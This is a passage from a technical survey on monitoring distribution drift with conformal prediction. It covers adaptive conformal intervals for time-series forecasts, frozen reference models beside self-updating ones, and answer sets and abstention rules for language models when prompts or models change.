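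The simulations compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference on streams of 10,000 cases with sudden jumps in noise, slowly growing noise, a steadily growing bias, or no change. The best step size for adaptive conformal inference differed between streams, and DriftOCP did about as well as the best one in each. In the stream with growing bias, the true values had risen 20 units by the end, relative to a noise level of 0.5, and the model never changed. The intervals had to reach more than 20 units to either side of the prediction to cover them. Recalibration preserves coverage in such a case, but only retraining makes the intervals useful again, so an operator should retrain when the recalibrated sets are too large to use.

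### A frozen reference beside an adaptive model

The problem is harder when the model keeps learning, because it may correct its errors before a monitor has counted enough of them to raise an alarm. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a random forest that continuously updates its decision trees and replaces outdated ones. A separate CUSUM monitor added up the forest's excess errors and raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold.

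With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 points. It missed 8 percent of changes of about 33 points but 96 percent of changes of 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to larger changes. With a threshold of 50, a jump of 33 points would have to last about 156 cases to cause an alarm, and the monitor detected none of 100 such changes. When Minato and colleagues stopped the forest from replacing trees, the monitor detected 49. The forest had mostly recovered in the runs where the monitor raised no alarm, so users did not get bad predictions for long, but the operator would not have learned that the data had changed.

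An operator can avoid this blind spot by running a frozen copy of the original model and monitoring its errors too. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this on models that forecast 96 time steps ahead, with an adapter that learns to correct the forecasts. They introduced a lasting change into 45 runs. Within 960 steps, a detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of those runs, while the same detector on the adapter's errors raised none. The detector on the frozen model's errors also raised no alarms in 45 matching runs without the change.

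Operators can also use the frozen model to check whether adaptation is worthwhile. When labels arrived with realistic delays, the adapter made larger errors than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. But operators can't use the frozen model to detect errors that adaptation causes, and after a permanent change its alarm stays on until they replace the reference.

Dependent data can cause false alarms even with a frozen reference. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so their scores are similar even when nothing has changed. In a simulation without any change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. On real data, scoring only every 96th forecast lowered the number of unmodified runs with an alarm from 45 out of 45 to 10 or 11. An alarm on dependent data is a reason to investigate, but the nominal false alarm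 rate doesn't apply.

Operators of an adaptive model still need to know when adaptation has stopped working. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that update themselves on unlabelled data. The monitor compares the adapting model's average error since deployment with the frozen model's error on the original data, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a tolerance. An alarm means the operator should take the model offline and retrain it. The monitor raises no alarm for shifts that the model has adapted to successfully.

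The version without labels uses the model's uncertainty in place of its error, and the monitor recomputes the uncertainty cutoff on the old labelled data after each update. Like other label-free monitors, it raises no alarm if the model becomes confidently wrong.

### Choosing the response

Oda measured how much accuracy improves when a model is retrained after every alarm, using 2,000 labels each time. On the two streams where the relation between inputs and labels changed, retraining raised accuracy from 87 to 92 percent and from 60 to 86 percent. On the stream where only the inputs changed, it raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. A policy that retrained only after diagnosing a change in the relation between inputs and labels did as well on the first two streams and used no labels on the third. The model was still correct for the new inputs on the third stream, so this result does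 not apply to covariate shifts that bring kinds of inputs the model has never learned.

Recalibrating prediction sets is the right response if the resulting sets are still small enough to use. If they are too large, or if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the model needs retraining. If the new inputs barely resemble the old ones, a hospital should stop using the model for those patients until it has labels for them.

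An automatic response to an alarm can do more damage than the shift itself. In experiments by Han and colleagues, a disturbance lasting three time steps in a weather series set off an alarm that reset the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty, among other things. For two of the three forecasting models, the adapter's errors then grew out of control in every run. For the third, the final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for an adapter without any alarm. Across all 450 runs, removing only the reset cut runaway failures from 60 to 1.

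## Is interval width a drift signal in time-series forecasts?

Interval width usually grows when a forecaster's errors grow, but it lags behind them. It also changes when an operator changes the settings of the conformal method. Operators therefore also need to track coverage over recent forecasts and the direction of the errors.

### Why forecasts are a special case

Suppose a hospital forecasts each day how many patients it will admit the next day. Neighbouring days resemble each other, because a wave of influenza raises admissions for weeks, so the data are not exchangeable even when nothing has gone wrong. Admissions also normally rise every winter and fall every weekend. A standard conformal test martingale could therefore raise alarms all year.

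Labels are less of a problem because the hospital learns the true number for every forecast, after a delay equal to the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). Longer horizons delay the check and are harder to cover. In *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026), coverage stayed within two points of the 90 percent target on every series at one and five steps ahead, but averaged 87.1 percent at 22 steps. An operator who pooled the horizons would not notice this shortfall, which the paper attributes to the forecasting model and not to the calibration.

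### What sets the width

A basic forecast interval is the forecast plus or minus a threshold q, so its width is 2q. The simplest method takes the absolute errors of recent forecasts, say the last 100, and uses their 90th percentile as q. The width then depends only on how large the recent errors were.

Adaptive conformal inference also changes the percentile after each hit or miss, so the width depends on recent misses too. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) reports that, on Amazon's daily share price, a step size of 0.1 kept coverage very close to 90 percent but frequently made the interval infinite. One infinite interval makes the average width infinite, so an operator should plot the median width and the share of infinite intervals.

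Their own method, conformal PID, borrows the feedback rule that industrial controllers use to hold a machine at a set temperature. It sets the threshold directly, as a sum of three terms:

$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha) + r_t\Big(\sum_{i \le t} (\text{miss}_i - \alpha)\Big).$$

The first term comes from a scorecaster, a second model that forecasts the next threshold from past errors. Without a scorecaster, the first term is the previous threshold. The second term widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. The third depends on the total number of excess misses so far. The function r grows steeply as that total approaches a limit, so a long shortfall in coverage forces wide intervals.

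Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size η to a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error is 30 admissions, η is 3, so a miss raises the threshold by 2.7 and a hit lowers it by 0.3. Three misses in a row would raise a threshold of 16 to about 24, and undoing that would take 27 hits. Misses cluster when errors close in time are similar, so a short run of chance misses can widen the hospital's intervals for a month.

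The scorecaster can also widen intervals at predictable times. On half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, it learned how the forecaster's errors varied through the day, and interval width followed that pattern. An operator should compare such widths with those at the same hour on earlier days. Recording the three terms separately shows whether a widening comes from an expected pattern, a recent miss or a long shortfall in coverage.

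### Two changes with the same width

If the hospital's forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 admissions, the 90 percent interval is the forecast ± 16.4 admissions.

If volatility doubles, the standard deviation rises to 20 and the interval has to widen to ± 32.9. If instead the noise stays at 10 but a neighbouring clinic closes, the forecast might now be 20 admissions too low every day. The absolute error would then exceed 32.8 on one day in ten, so the interval would have to widen by almost as much, to ± 32.8.

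The signed residual, which is the true number minus the forecast, distinguishes doubled volatility from a constant bias. Over 50 days of doubled volatility, its average is close to zero, with a standard error of 2.8, and it is positive on about half of the days. Under the constant bias, its average is close to 20, with a standard error of 1.4, and it is positive on 98 percent of the days. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, the standard errors are about 1.7 times as large, but the difference is still clear. Adding 20 to every forecast removes the bias and brings the interval back to ± 16.4, but shifting the forecasts doesn't help when volatility has doubled.

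Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, put conformal intervals around one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States. One model's forecasts were too low for much of the 2011–12 season. Because the intervals were symmetric, they widened on both sides to cover the true values, which made their lower limits unrealistically low.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use separate thresholds for positive and negative errors. With these thresholds, the hospital's biased forecast would get an interval from 3.6 to 36.4 admissions above the forecast. This interval has the same width as the original, so width would not reveal the bias. The operator would have to track how far the middle of the interval lies from the forecast.

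### How late the widening comes

An interval based on a rolling threshold widens only as new errors replace old ones. The table shows the hospital's interval and its coverage on that day, assuming the threshold comes from the last 100 daily errors and ignoring sampling noise.

| New errors in the window | Volatility doubles | Forecast 20 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 16 (59%) | ± 16 (36%) |
| 10 | ± 18 (63%) | ± 19 (47%) |
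| 25 | ± 21 (71%) | ± 24 (65%) |
| 50 | ± 26 (81%) | ± 29 (80%) |
| 100 | ± 33 (90%) | ± 33 (90%) |

Coverage falls on the day of the change, while the width takes 100 days to adjust fully. After ten days of doubled volatility, the interval is only about 10 percent wider, which is easy to overlook, but the hospital has counted about four misses instead of the usual one. If misses were independent and coverage were still 90 percent, the probability of four or more misses in ten days would be about 1 percent. For forecasts a week ahead, both signals start a week later.

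### Narrower intervals, worse forecasts

Many forecasters also estimate how noisy each outcome will be, and the conformal method then multiplies its threshold by that estimate. Suppose the true standard deviation stays at 20 admissions, but the model's estimate drops to 10. The interval immediately shrinks from ± 32.9 to ± 16.4, and coverage falls to 59 percent. The width recovers only as misses raise the threshold.

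A drop in noise can also hide forecast bias. If the noise falls from 20 admissions to 10 while the forecast becomes 10 too low, a correctly calibrated interval narrows from ± 32.9 to ± 22.8. This would look like an improvement to the operator, although an unbiased forecast would need only ± 16.4. An average signed residual of 10 would reveal the bias.

### Widths that depend on the settings

Tuning the conformal method can change interval width even when the data and forecasts stay the same. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 conformal PID controllers on the same simulated series with the same forecasts. All had coverage between 90.1 and 90.9 percent, but the average interval from a standard configuration was 3 percent wider than the narrowest average.

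Interval width also depends on the step size and the forecasting model, and a model upgrade can change it far more than a real drift would. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) forecasts the hourly temperature in Dallas by repeating the value from 24 hours earlier. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 gave intervals 10.4 degrees wide with 90.0 percent coverage. Slower adaptation, with a step size of 0.015, widened the intervals to 11.5 degrees and lowered coverage to 89.4 percent. Replacing the forecast with a linear regression on recent values cut the width to 2.6 degrees.

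A short calibration window gives a noisy threshold, but a long one includes outdated errors. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, predicted Dubai apartment prices. With models trained on the last 16 weeks, thresholds from the last 16 weeks gave an average width of 0.97 on a logarithmic scale, and coverage was typically 3.0 percentage points from its target. Thresholds from the whole history gave a width of 1.41, and coverage was 6.2 points off.

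The method automatically chooses the window of recent errors used to set the threshold. It checks whether the threshold from each candidate window would have had the right coverage over shorter, more recent windows, and weighs any discrepancy against sampling error. In a simulation with a drifting mean, the average coverage error was 3.3 points, compared with 7.2 when the threshold was based on the whole history. Without drift, both were off by about 0.5 points. In theory, the best window length is proportional to the drift rate to the power −2/3, so if drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. An operator could plot the chosen length as a further drift signal, since a sudden shortening suggests that recent errors no longer resemble older ones.

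### Simulations with and without a shift

Serial dependence alone does little damage to coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares conformal methods on three kinds of stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Coverage stayed very close to 90 percent for most methods. After a shift in the mean, several methods failed, and coverage fell to 81 percent for one that used only a recent window of errors.

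Susmann and colleagues tested four adaptive algorithms from their software package on series of 500 independent values, with a forecast that was always correct on average. In half of the series, the standard deviation jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 midway, so a correct 90 percent interval had to widen from ± 0.33 to ± 1.15. All four algorithms had coverage near the target without the jump. When it occurred, AgACI and FACI, which combine several step sizes, kept their coverage, but the other two covered too few values. A modest widening can therefore mean that the method is adapting too slowly to a large change.

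The study also measured how much interval width varied by adding up the absolute changes from one step to the next. SAOCP had the highest total, and its intervals were jagged even before the jump, so an alarm on its width would need a wider margin than one on AgACI or FACI.

The width can also stay too large for a long time after a change. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, simulated 1,000 steps in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the first 250. They compared two methods with the same kind of regression model and the same adaptive rule. The usual forward method had 95.5 percent coverage and an average width of 4.13, while their retrospective method had 90.5 percent coverage and an average width of 2.89.

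The forward method's intervals were wider because its calibration set included errors that its model would no longer have made. Just after the change, the model has learned mostly from outdated cases and makes large errors. A forward method keeps these errors in its calibration set even after the model has recovered. The retrospective method instead recalculates the error for every recent case as if the current model, fitted without that case, had predicted it.

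On electricity prices and on AIG's share price around the 2008 financial crisis, the forward methods' coverage dropped sharply and their intervals grew much wider, then both gradually recovered. The retrospective method kept its coverage nearly constant, and its intervals barely widened. Width is therefore a weaker drift signal when a method adapts better, so an operator who switches to such a method should keep the old intervals running for comparison.

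### Local coverage as an alarm

Local coverage is the share of recent intervals that contained the true value, and local width is the average width of those intervals. Jun and Ohn average both over 250 steps and suggest reading them together. High coverage with very wide intervals may mean that the calibration window contains outdated cases. Unstable coverage or erratic widths may mean that the window is too short.

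*SPACE* (2026) uses 30-step windows and counts those in which coverage is more than 10 points from a 90 percent target. If misses were independent and coverage were exactly on target, about 2.6 percent of windows would be counted by chance, so an alarm should trigger when the share rises above that level. Clustered misses would raise that chance level.

Opoku and Banahene tested local coverage as an alarm for breaks in simulated series, using the shortfall in the coverage of rolling intervals over the last 50 steps. When the level, variance and rhythm of a series changed together, this signal detected the break within 300 steps in 97 percent of runs. A label-free score, which compared the rhythm of recent data with that of earlier data, detected it in 51 percent. When only the rhythm changed abruptly, both signals did hardly better than chance. When the rhythm changed gradually, the label-free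 score had a median delay of 22 steps, compared with 64 for the coverage signal, but it raised more false alarms.

On real stock-market data, local coverage gave a late signal. In 2022, a volatile year, rolling intervals for daily movements of the S&P 500 had 75 percent coverage, and adaptive conformal inference had 86 percent. The study's own intervals had their lowest coverage in January, also 75 percent. Of the 91 months evaluated, the shortfall signal ranked January 26th and March to July between third and ninth, although the intervals' coverage had recovered to 91 percent by March.

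Local coverage can still matter a lot in an epidemic. In the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble forecast of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California was repeatedly too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that its 80 percent intervals missed the true number in eight out of ten weeks. Conformal PID missed it in three, because its scorecaster had learned from the same errors in other states. A second epidemic system, *EpiEvolve* (2026), flags drift when its average weekly forecast error rises well above the initial level, or when public surveillance data show a new dominant variant. The variant check doesn't need outcomes, so it can work before any forecast errors are observed.

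### When the forecaster adapts itself

The guarantee of a martingale on forecast errors requires exchangeable scores. Han and colleagues found that self-adapting forecasters violate this requirement in two ways, so with these forecasters the guarantee may not be firmer than a limit on local coverage.

The first is the overlap between 96-step forecasts, which caused the false alarms noted earlier. If the errors at single steps are independent, the scores of two forecasts issued k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. High scores therefore come in long runs, and a bettor can profit from them even when the distribution has not changed.

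The second problem is that the adapter's learning can cause false alarms. The adapter estimates its own noise level and divides its errors by that estimate to get scores. In a simulation with an unchanging relation and independent noise, the estimate started too high and fell towards the true value, so each new score was larger than most earlier ones. The monitor raised between 33 and 42 alarms in each of the 60 runs. With the noise estimate held fixed, 1 to 3 runs in 60 had an alarm, about what a 5 percent false alarm rate allows. Shuffling the data made no difference, with alarms in all 60 runs with learning and in one run without. A warm-up of at least 2,000 steps, which let the estimate settle before monitoring began, removed all the false alarms.

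After the noise estimate was fixed, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 45 unmodified runs on real data, and so did a martingale on the errors of frozen forecasting models. Real forecast errors depend on one another even without adaptation. Scoring each of the 96 steps separately removed the overlap, but 21 to 90 of the 90 runs still had an alarm, depending on the step.

When a model adapts to a lasting change, its interval width also soon stops showing that change. In the experiment with a frozen reference, the adapter corrected its forecasts within one horizon, while the frozen model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level 2,000 steps later. The adapter's intervals would soon return to their old width, while the frozen model's would stay wide. To set an alarm limit on either width, an operator can replay the monitor on a past year without known faults and count how often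 it would have raised an alarm. This gives no guarantee, but unlike the nominal rate, it accounts for the dependence in the operator's own data.

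## What happens to language models' answer sets when prompts change?

When prompts change, a language model's answer sets often miss the correct answer more often than the target error rate allows, and the sets can shrink at the same time. Replacing the model can have the same effect unless the operator recalibrates. An operator who learns the correct answers can detect the failure. Without them, the operator can still track set size and the abstention rate, but these may hardly change when the model is confidently wrong.

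### Sets of options, sets of samples, and "I don't know"

The simplest use of conformal prediction with language models treats a multiple-choice question as classification. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave the open model LLaMA-13B four-option questions from 16 MMLU subjects. They turned the model's scores for the letters A to D into probabilities, averaged these over ten versions of the prompt, and applied split conformal prediction with the probability-threshold score. The usual coverage guarantee applies to the resulting sets. Coverage within each subject was close to the 90 percent target, and sets were generally larger in subjects where the model was less accurate.

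Operators of commercial models often can't see these probabilities. Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, asked each question 20 times and used the share of answers that chose an option as its probability. An option chosen 14 times has a probability of 0.70 and a score of 0.30. With separate calibration for each subject, Llama-3.1-8B's answer sets left out the correct answer on 8.8 percent of MMLU questions, against a target of 10 percent, and contained 1.98 options on average.

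A free-form question has no options to score, so the system must generate candidate answers. Quach and colleagues (2024) extended prediction sets to generated text, and *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple calibration step. For each calibration question, the developers count how many answers the model must generate to get an acceptable one. They then use the usual rank rule to choose one of these counts, with the accepted failure rate β in place of α. If that count is eight, the system generates eight answers to every new question, and the set contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − β. On trivia questions with β = 0.10, 8 to 9 percent of the sets from four models had no acceptable answer.

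If the developers fix the number of samples in advance, they may be unable to reach their target miss rate. If 27 of 99 calibration questions get no acceptable answer in ten samples, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 27/100, however they filter the samples. Counting every sampled answer in a set also exaggerates uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that sets for trivia questions held eight or nine answers on average, but only 1.03 to 1.08 after the researchers merged answers with the same meaning. An operator who monitors set size should count distinct meanings.

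A system can also give one answer, or say "I don't know" if its confidence is below a threshold. Yadkori and colleagues called this conformal abstention. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses it to control the selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the answers given. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. The method starts with the strictest threshold and uses labelled questions to compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. If the bound is below the target, it tries the next looser threshold, and it stops at the first failure. The selective risk is then at most the target with a chosen probability over the calibration data, such as 90 percent.

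*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee on how often the system answers rather than abstains. Many abstention rules have weaker guarantees. For example, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds on held-out data but offers no conformal guarantee under distribution shift.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing individual claims from long answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers calibrate this filter. They find, for each calibration question, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true, then take the usual conformal quantile of these thresholds. With a 90 percent target, at least 90 percent of filtered answers contain no false claim, and an empty answer counts as a success.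 A small calibration set makes the filter strict. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 30 calibration questions, so for a 95 percent target the threshold is the strictest of the 30.

### Changes that break exchangeability

New subjects, phrasing and groups of users all change the questions. In systems that retrieve documents before answering, updating the document collection changes what the model reads. A new model changes the scores even if every question stays the same, so a routine upgrade can cause a shift.

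The list of options can change too. Saeed and colleagues added a near-duplicate of one option, which left the task the same and which a person would hardly have noticed. The accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 73 percent on unaltered questions to 59 percent. The accuracy of a version with 4 billion parameters fell from 91 to 90 percent.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

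Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, where coverage was about 83 percent instead of 90. Coverage fell less between closely related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90 percent, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short of 90 percent. They then reweighted the calibration questions using a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject. They converted each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and used a classifier on these numbers to estimate likelihood-ratio weights. They also replaced the new prompt's own weight with the largest calibration weight, so that one unusual prompt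 can't force a set containing every answer.

This weighting raised the median coverage of every model, most where coverage had been worst, and made the sets modestly larger. However, the whole batch shares one threshold, so a failure affects every prompt in it. If the effective sample size falls below nine, the substitute weight exceeds 10 percent of the total, and every prompt gets all six options. The classifier can also produce useless weights, as it did for Leong's safety classifiers. Lin and colleagues warn operators not to mistake larger sets for a more reliable model.

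Changing the subject of the questions can also produce empty sets. Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B to a target miss rate of 28 percent on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. On 13 other subjects, the miss rate usually exceeded the target, and it reached 83 percent in mathematics. The sets often averaged less than one option, which means some were empty.

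Their remedy is to decline unusual questions. They measure the entropy of the model's answers to each question, turn it into a conformal p-value, and refuse to answer if the p-value is low. The miss rate fell to 15 percent for the mathematics questions that passed this test. A stricter version counts a calibration question only if its own set would have contained the right answer, which can only lower the p-values. With psychology as the calibration subject, the sets for the questions this version accepted held exactly one option on average, and most subjects had no misses. These results cover only accepted questions, and the test still accepts questions that the model answers wrongly with low entropy.

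### When a single option is the answer

Software often needs one answer, so an operator may let the system answer only when its prediction set contains one option. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit this rule's selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 prediction sets miss the right answer, and 40 contain one option. If all 10 misses are among those 40, a quarter of the answers given are wrong, even though coverage is 90 percent.

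Saeed and colleagues compared this rule with certified thresholds in 27 tests, using nine shifted sets of questions and three training runs of each model. Their shifts included new subjects, rare categories and altered options. They set the target risk at 10 percent.

| Rule for answering | Model | Shifted questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set holds one option | Qwen3-0.6B | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
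| Prediction set holds one option | Qwen3-4B | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Top probability, certified threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Top probability, certified threshold | Qwen3-4B | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | Qwen3-4B | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The learned score combines the top probability with other signs of uncertainty, such as its lead over the runner-up and the number of options. A top probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with two, which probably explains why a single threshold on it transferred poorly. The certified rules in the table were calibrated on data that included two other shifted tasks, but their certified error rate still isn't guaranteed under unseen shifts, and every rule exceeded its target in some tests.

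### An alarm for a question-answering service

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* describes a monitor that compares the system's misses with a certified limit. In the main experiment, eight retrieval nodes each search their own documents. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores ten candidate answers against each node's results, and a hub combines the scores into an answer set. The threshold comes from 80 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10 percent. An independent audit then gives the allowance, an upper confidence bound on the miss rate.

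The monitor bets that misses exceed the allowance. If $b_t$ is the allowance, $\lambda_t$ the stake and $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, its wealth is

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t (M_t - b_t)\big).$$

If the allowed miss rate is 17.5 percent and the stake is 0.4, each miss multiplies wealth by 1.33 and each hit by 0.93. At a miss rate of 23.6 percent, wealth typically passes the alarm threshold of 40 after about 310 questions. With a stake of 1, wealth would slowly shrink at that miss rate, so the monitor adjusts the stake based on past results.

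Each test stream switched after 500 questions to one of 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. A separate audit classified a shift as harmful if the miss rate on the new questions was clearly above the allowed rate. Within 5,000 questions, the monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. It had detected 86 percent of the harmful shifts by question 1,500. In a second test on unused philosophy questions, the median delay was 149 questions. The monitor also raised no alarms when the scores changed without causing new misses, whereas a conformal test martingale raised alarms in up to 97 percent of such runs.

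The same scores were also used for online conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold after each answer. The table compares this method with the certified threshold, labeled "Fixed".

| Questions after the change | Fixed: misses | Fixed: set size | Online: misses | Online: set size | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.6% | 8.63 | 10.1% | 8.84 | No |
| Computer science | 23.6% | 7.71 | 10.2% | 8.54 | Yes |
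| Philosophy | 48.6% | 5.65 | 10.7% | 8.89 | Yes |

Online conformal prediction kept coverage at its target, as its update rule ensures, so its coverage barely revealed the shift. Its average set size was no better as a signal, since it fell slightly for computer science and rose slightly for philosophy. With a fixed threshold, the sets shrank as they missed the correct answer more often, so an alarm triggered by growing sets would not have detected either harmful shift.

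These answer sets were close to useless even before the shift. The fixed sets contained the right answer 87 percent of the time, while random sets with the same average size, 8.63 of the ten options, would have contained it 86 percent of the time. On philosophy, the fixed sets contained it 51 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for random sets of the same average size. The score is the average improbability of an option's words, so the philosophy options may have been harder to predict, which would push both right and wrong options over the threshold. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the alarm but weak evidence about how set size behaves on subjects where the model answers accurately.

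### Replacing the model

The monitor's guarantee still holds after a model replacement if the operator chooses the new model before drawing fresh labelled questions to calibrate it. In a test with two retrieval nodes, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Fresh calibration on 100 questions kept the miss rate at 8.9 percent, but setting the threshold from the outgoing model's scores raised it to 15.4 percent. The smaller model's scores were higher, so it needed an average threshold of 5.58, compared with 4.92 for the outgoing model.

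The alarm did not catch this mistake in any of 200 runs. With 100 calibration questions, the allowance was 17.5 percent, so the miss rate of 15.4 percent was within it. With 1,000 questions, the allowance would be about 12 percent, so the monitor could detect the mistake.

The order of the steps also matters. In a simulation, choosing the best of 100 candidate models and calibrating it on the same questions raised the miss rate from 10 to 15.9 percent. Repeated certification needs a Bonferroni correction that counts every attempt, including those that don't lead to deployment.

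A replacement doesn't necessarily hide an ongoing shift. When philosophy questions took over the stream, the growing wealth usually triggered a replacement, and the monitor still raised an alarm in 93 to 96 percent of runs. The experiments didn't refresh the documents or the retriever. Removing one node at a time was harmless in all 40 audited cases, and the monitor stayed silent in all 240 runs.

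Chen and colleagues saw a similar failure when they filtered claims written by Qwen3-4B with a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims. The share of fully factual answers fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Calibrating on the model's own claims prevented the drop. In another test, they replaced a quarter of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell and recovered only when the calibration data also contained enough false claims, but the resulting stricter threshold left many more answers empty. Training the same model further can also invalidate a threshold. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly, coverage can collapse before accuracy does. Saeed and colleagues note that recalibrating after each task restores coverage.

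### Who supplies the correct answers?

The refresh monitor requires someone to determine the correct answer to every question it bets on. An operator may decide in advance to leave some questions unlabelled, and the monitor then skips them. Correct answers may also arrive late, as long as the delay doesn't depend on whether the answer set missed the correct answer. A fixed delay of 100 questions postpones the alarm by 100 questions. An exam benchmark meets these conditions easily, but a chat service rarely has anyone to decide which answers were right.

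Lee and colleagues use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. Their method chooses among many confidence thresholds and learns from each rating. If the system answers a question with confidence 0.8 and the user marks the answer wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have produced the same error, so one rating updates all of them. If the system abstains, every threshold above that question's confidence would also have made it abstain. Over T questions, the selective risk can exceed its target by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the questions. In tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1, including streams that changed from one source of questions to another, the method controlled the selective risk.

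The method assumes a rating for every answer. If users mostly rate the answers they like, it will count too few errors and answer too often. When the ratings are complete, the method keeps the error rate near its target, so an operator would have to watch the share of questions it declines to detect drift.

### Abstention as a warning without labels

The models declined a larger share of questions under the shifts that Saeed and colleagues tested. With the learned score and a 10 percent risk target, Qwen3-4B declined 11 percent of familiar questions and 44 percent of shifted ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, the share rose from 41 to 62 percent. An operator could have seen either increase without knowing any of the correct answers.

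Some changes do not affect the model's confidence. When Saeed and colleagues made some news categories up to 100 times as common as others, as a new group of users might, detectors based on confidence or on the meaning of the text mostly missed the shift. A test that compared how often the model predicted each label in windows of 50 answers detected 95 to 99 percent of these shifts. Accuracy hardly fell, so most of these alarms would have been for harmless changes.

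Confident errors are the serious weakness. In two of the shifted datasets, Qwen3-0.6B had to sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories and financial news posts into 20. Even among the 5 percent of answers in which it was most confident, 30 to 60 percent were wrong. A stricter threshold would reject more questions but still let many of these errors through.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from familiar questions, leaving only wrong answers. With the learned score, Qwen3-4B declined to answer only 17 percent of these questions. Qwen3-0.6B declined 36 percent, compared with 41 percent of ordinary questions, so monitoring its abstention rate would not have revealed the problem.
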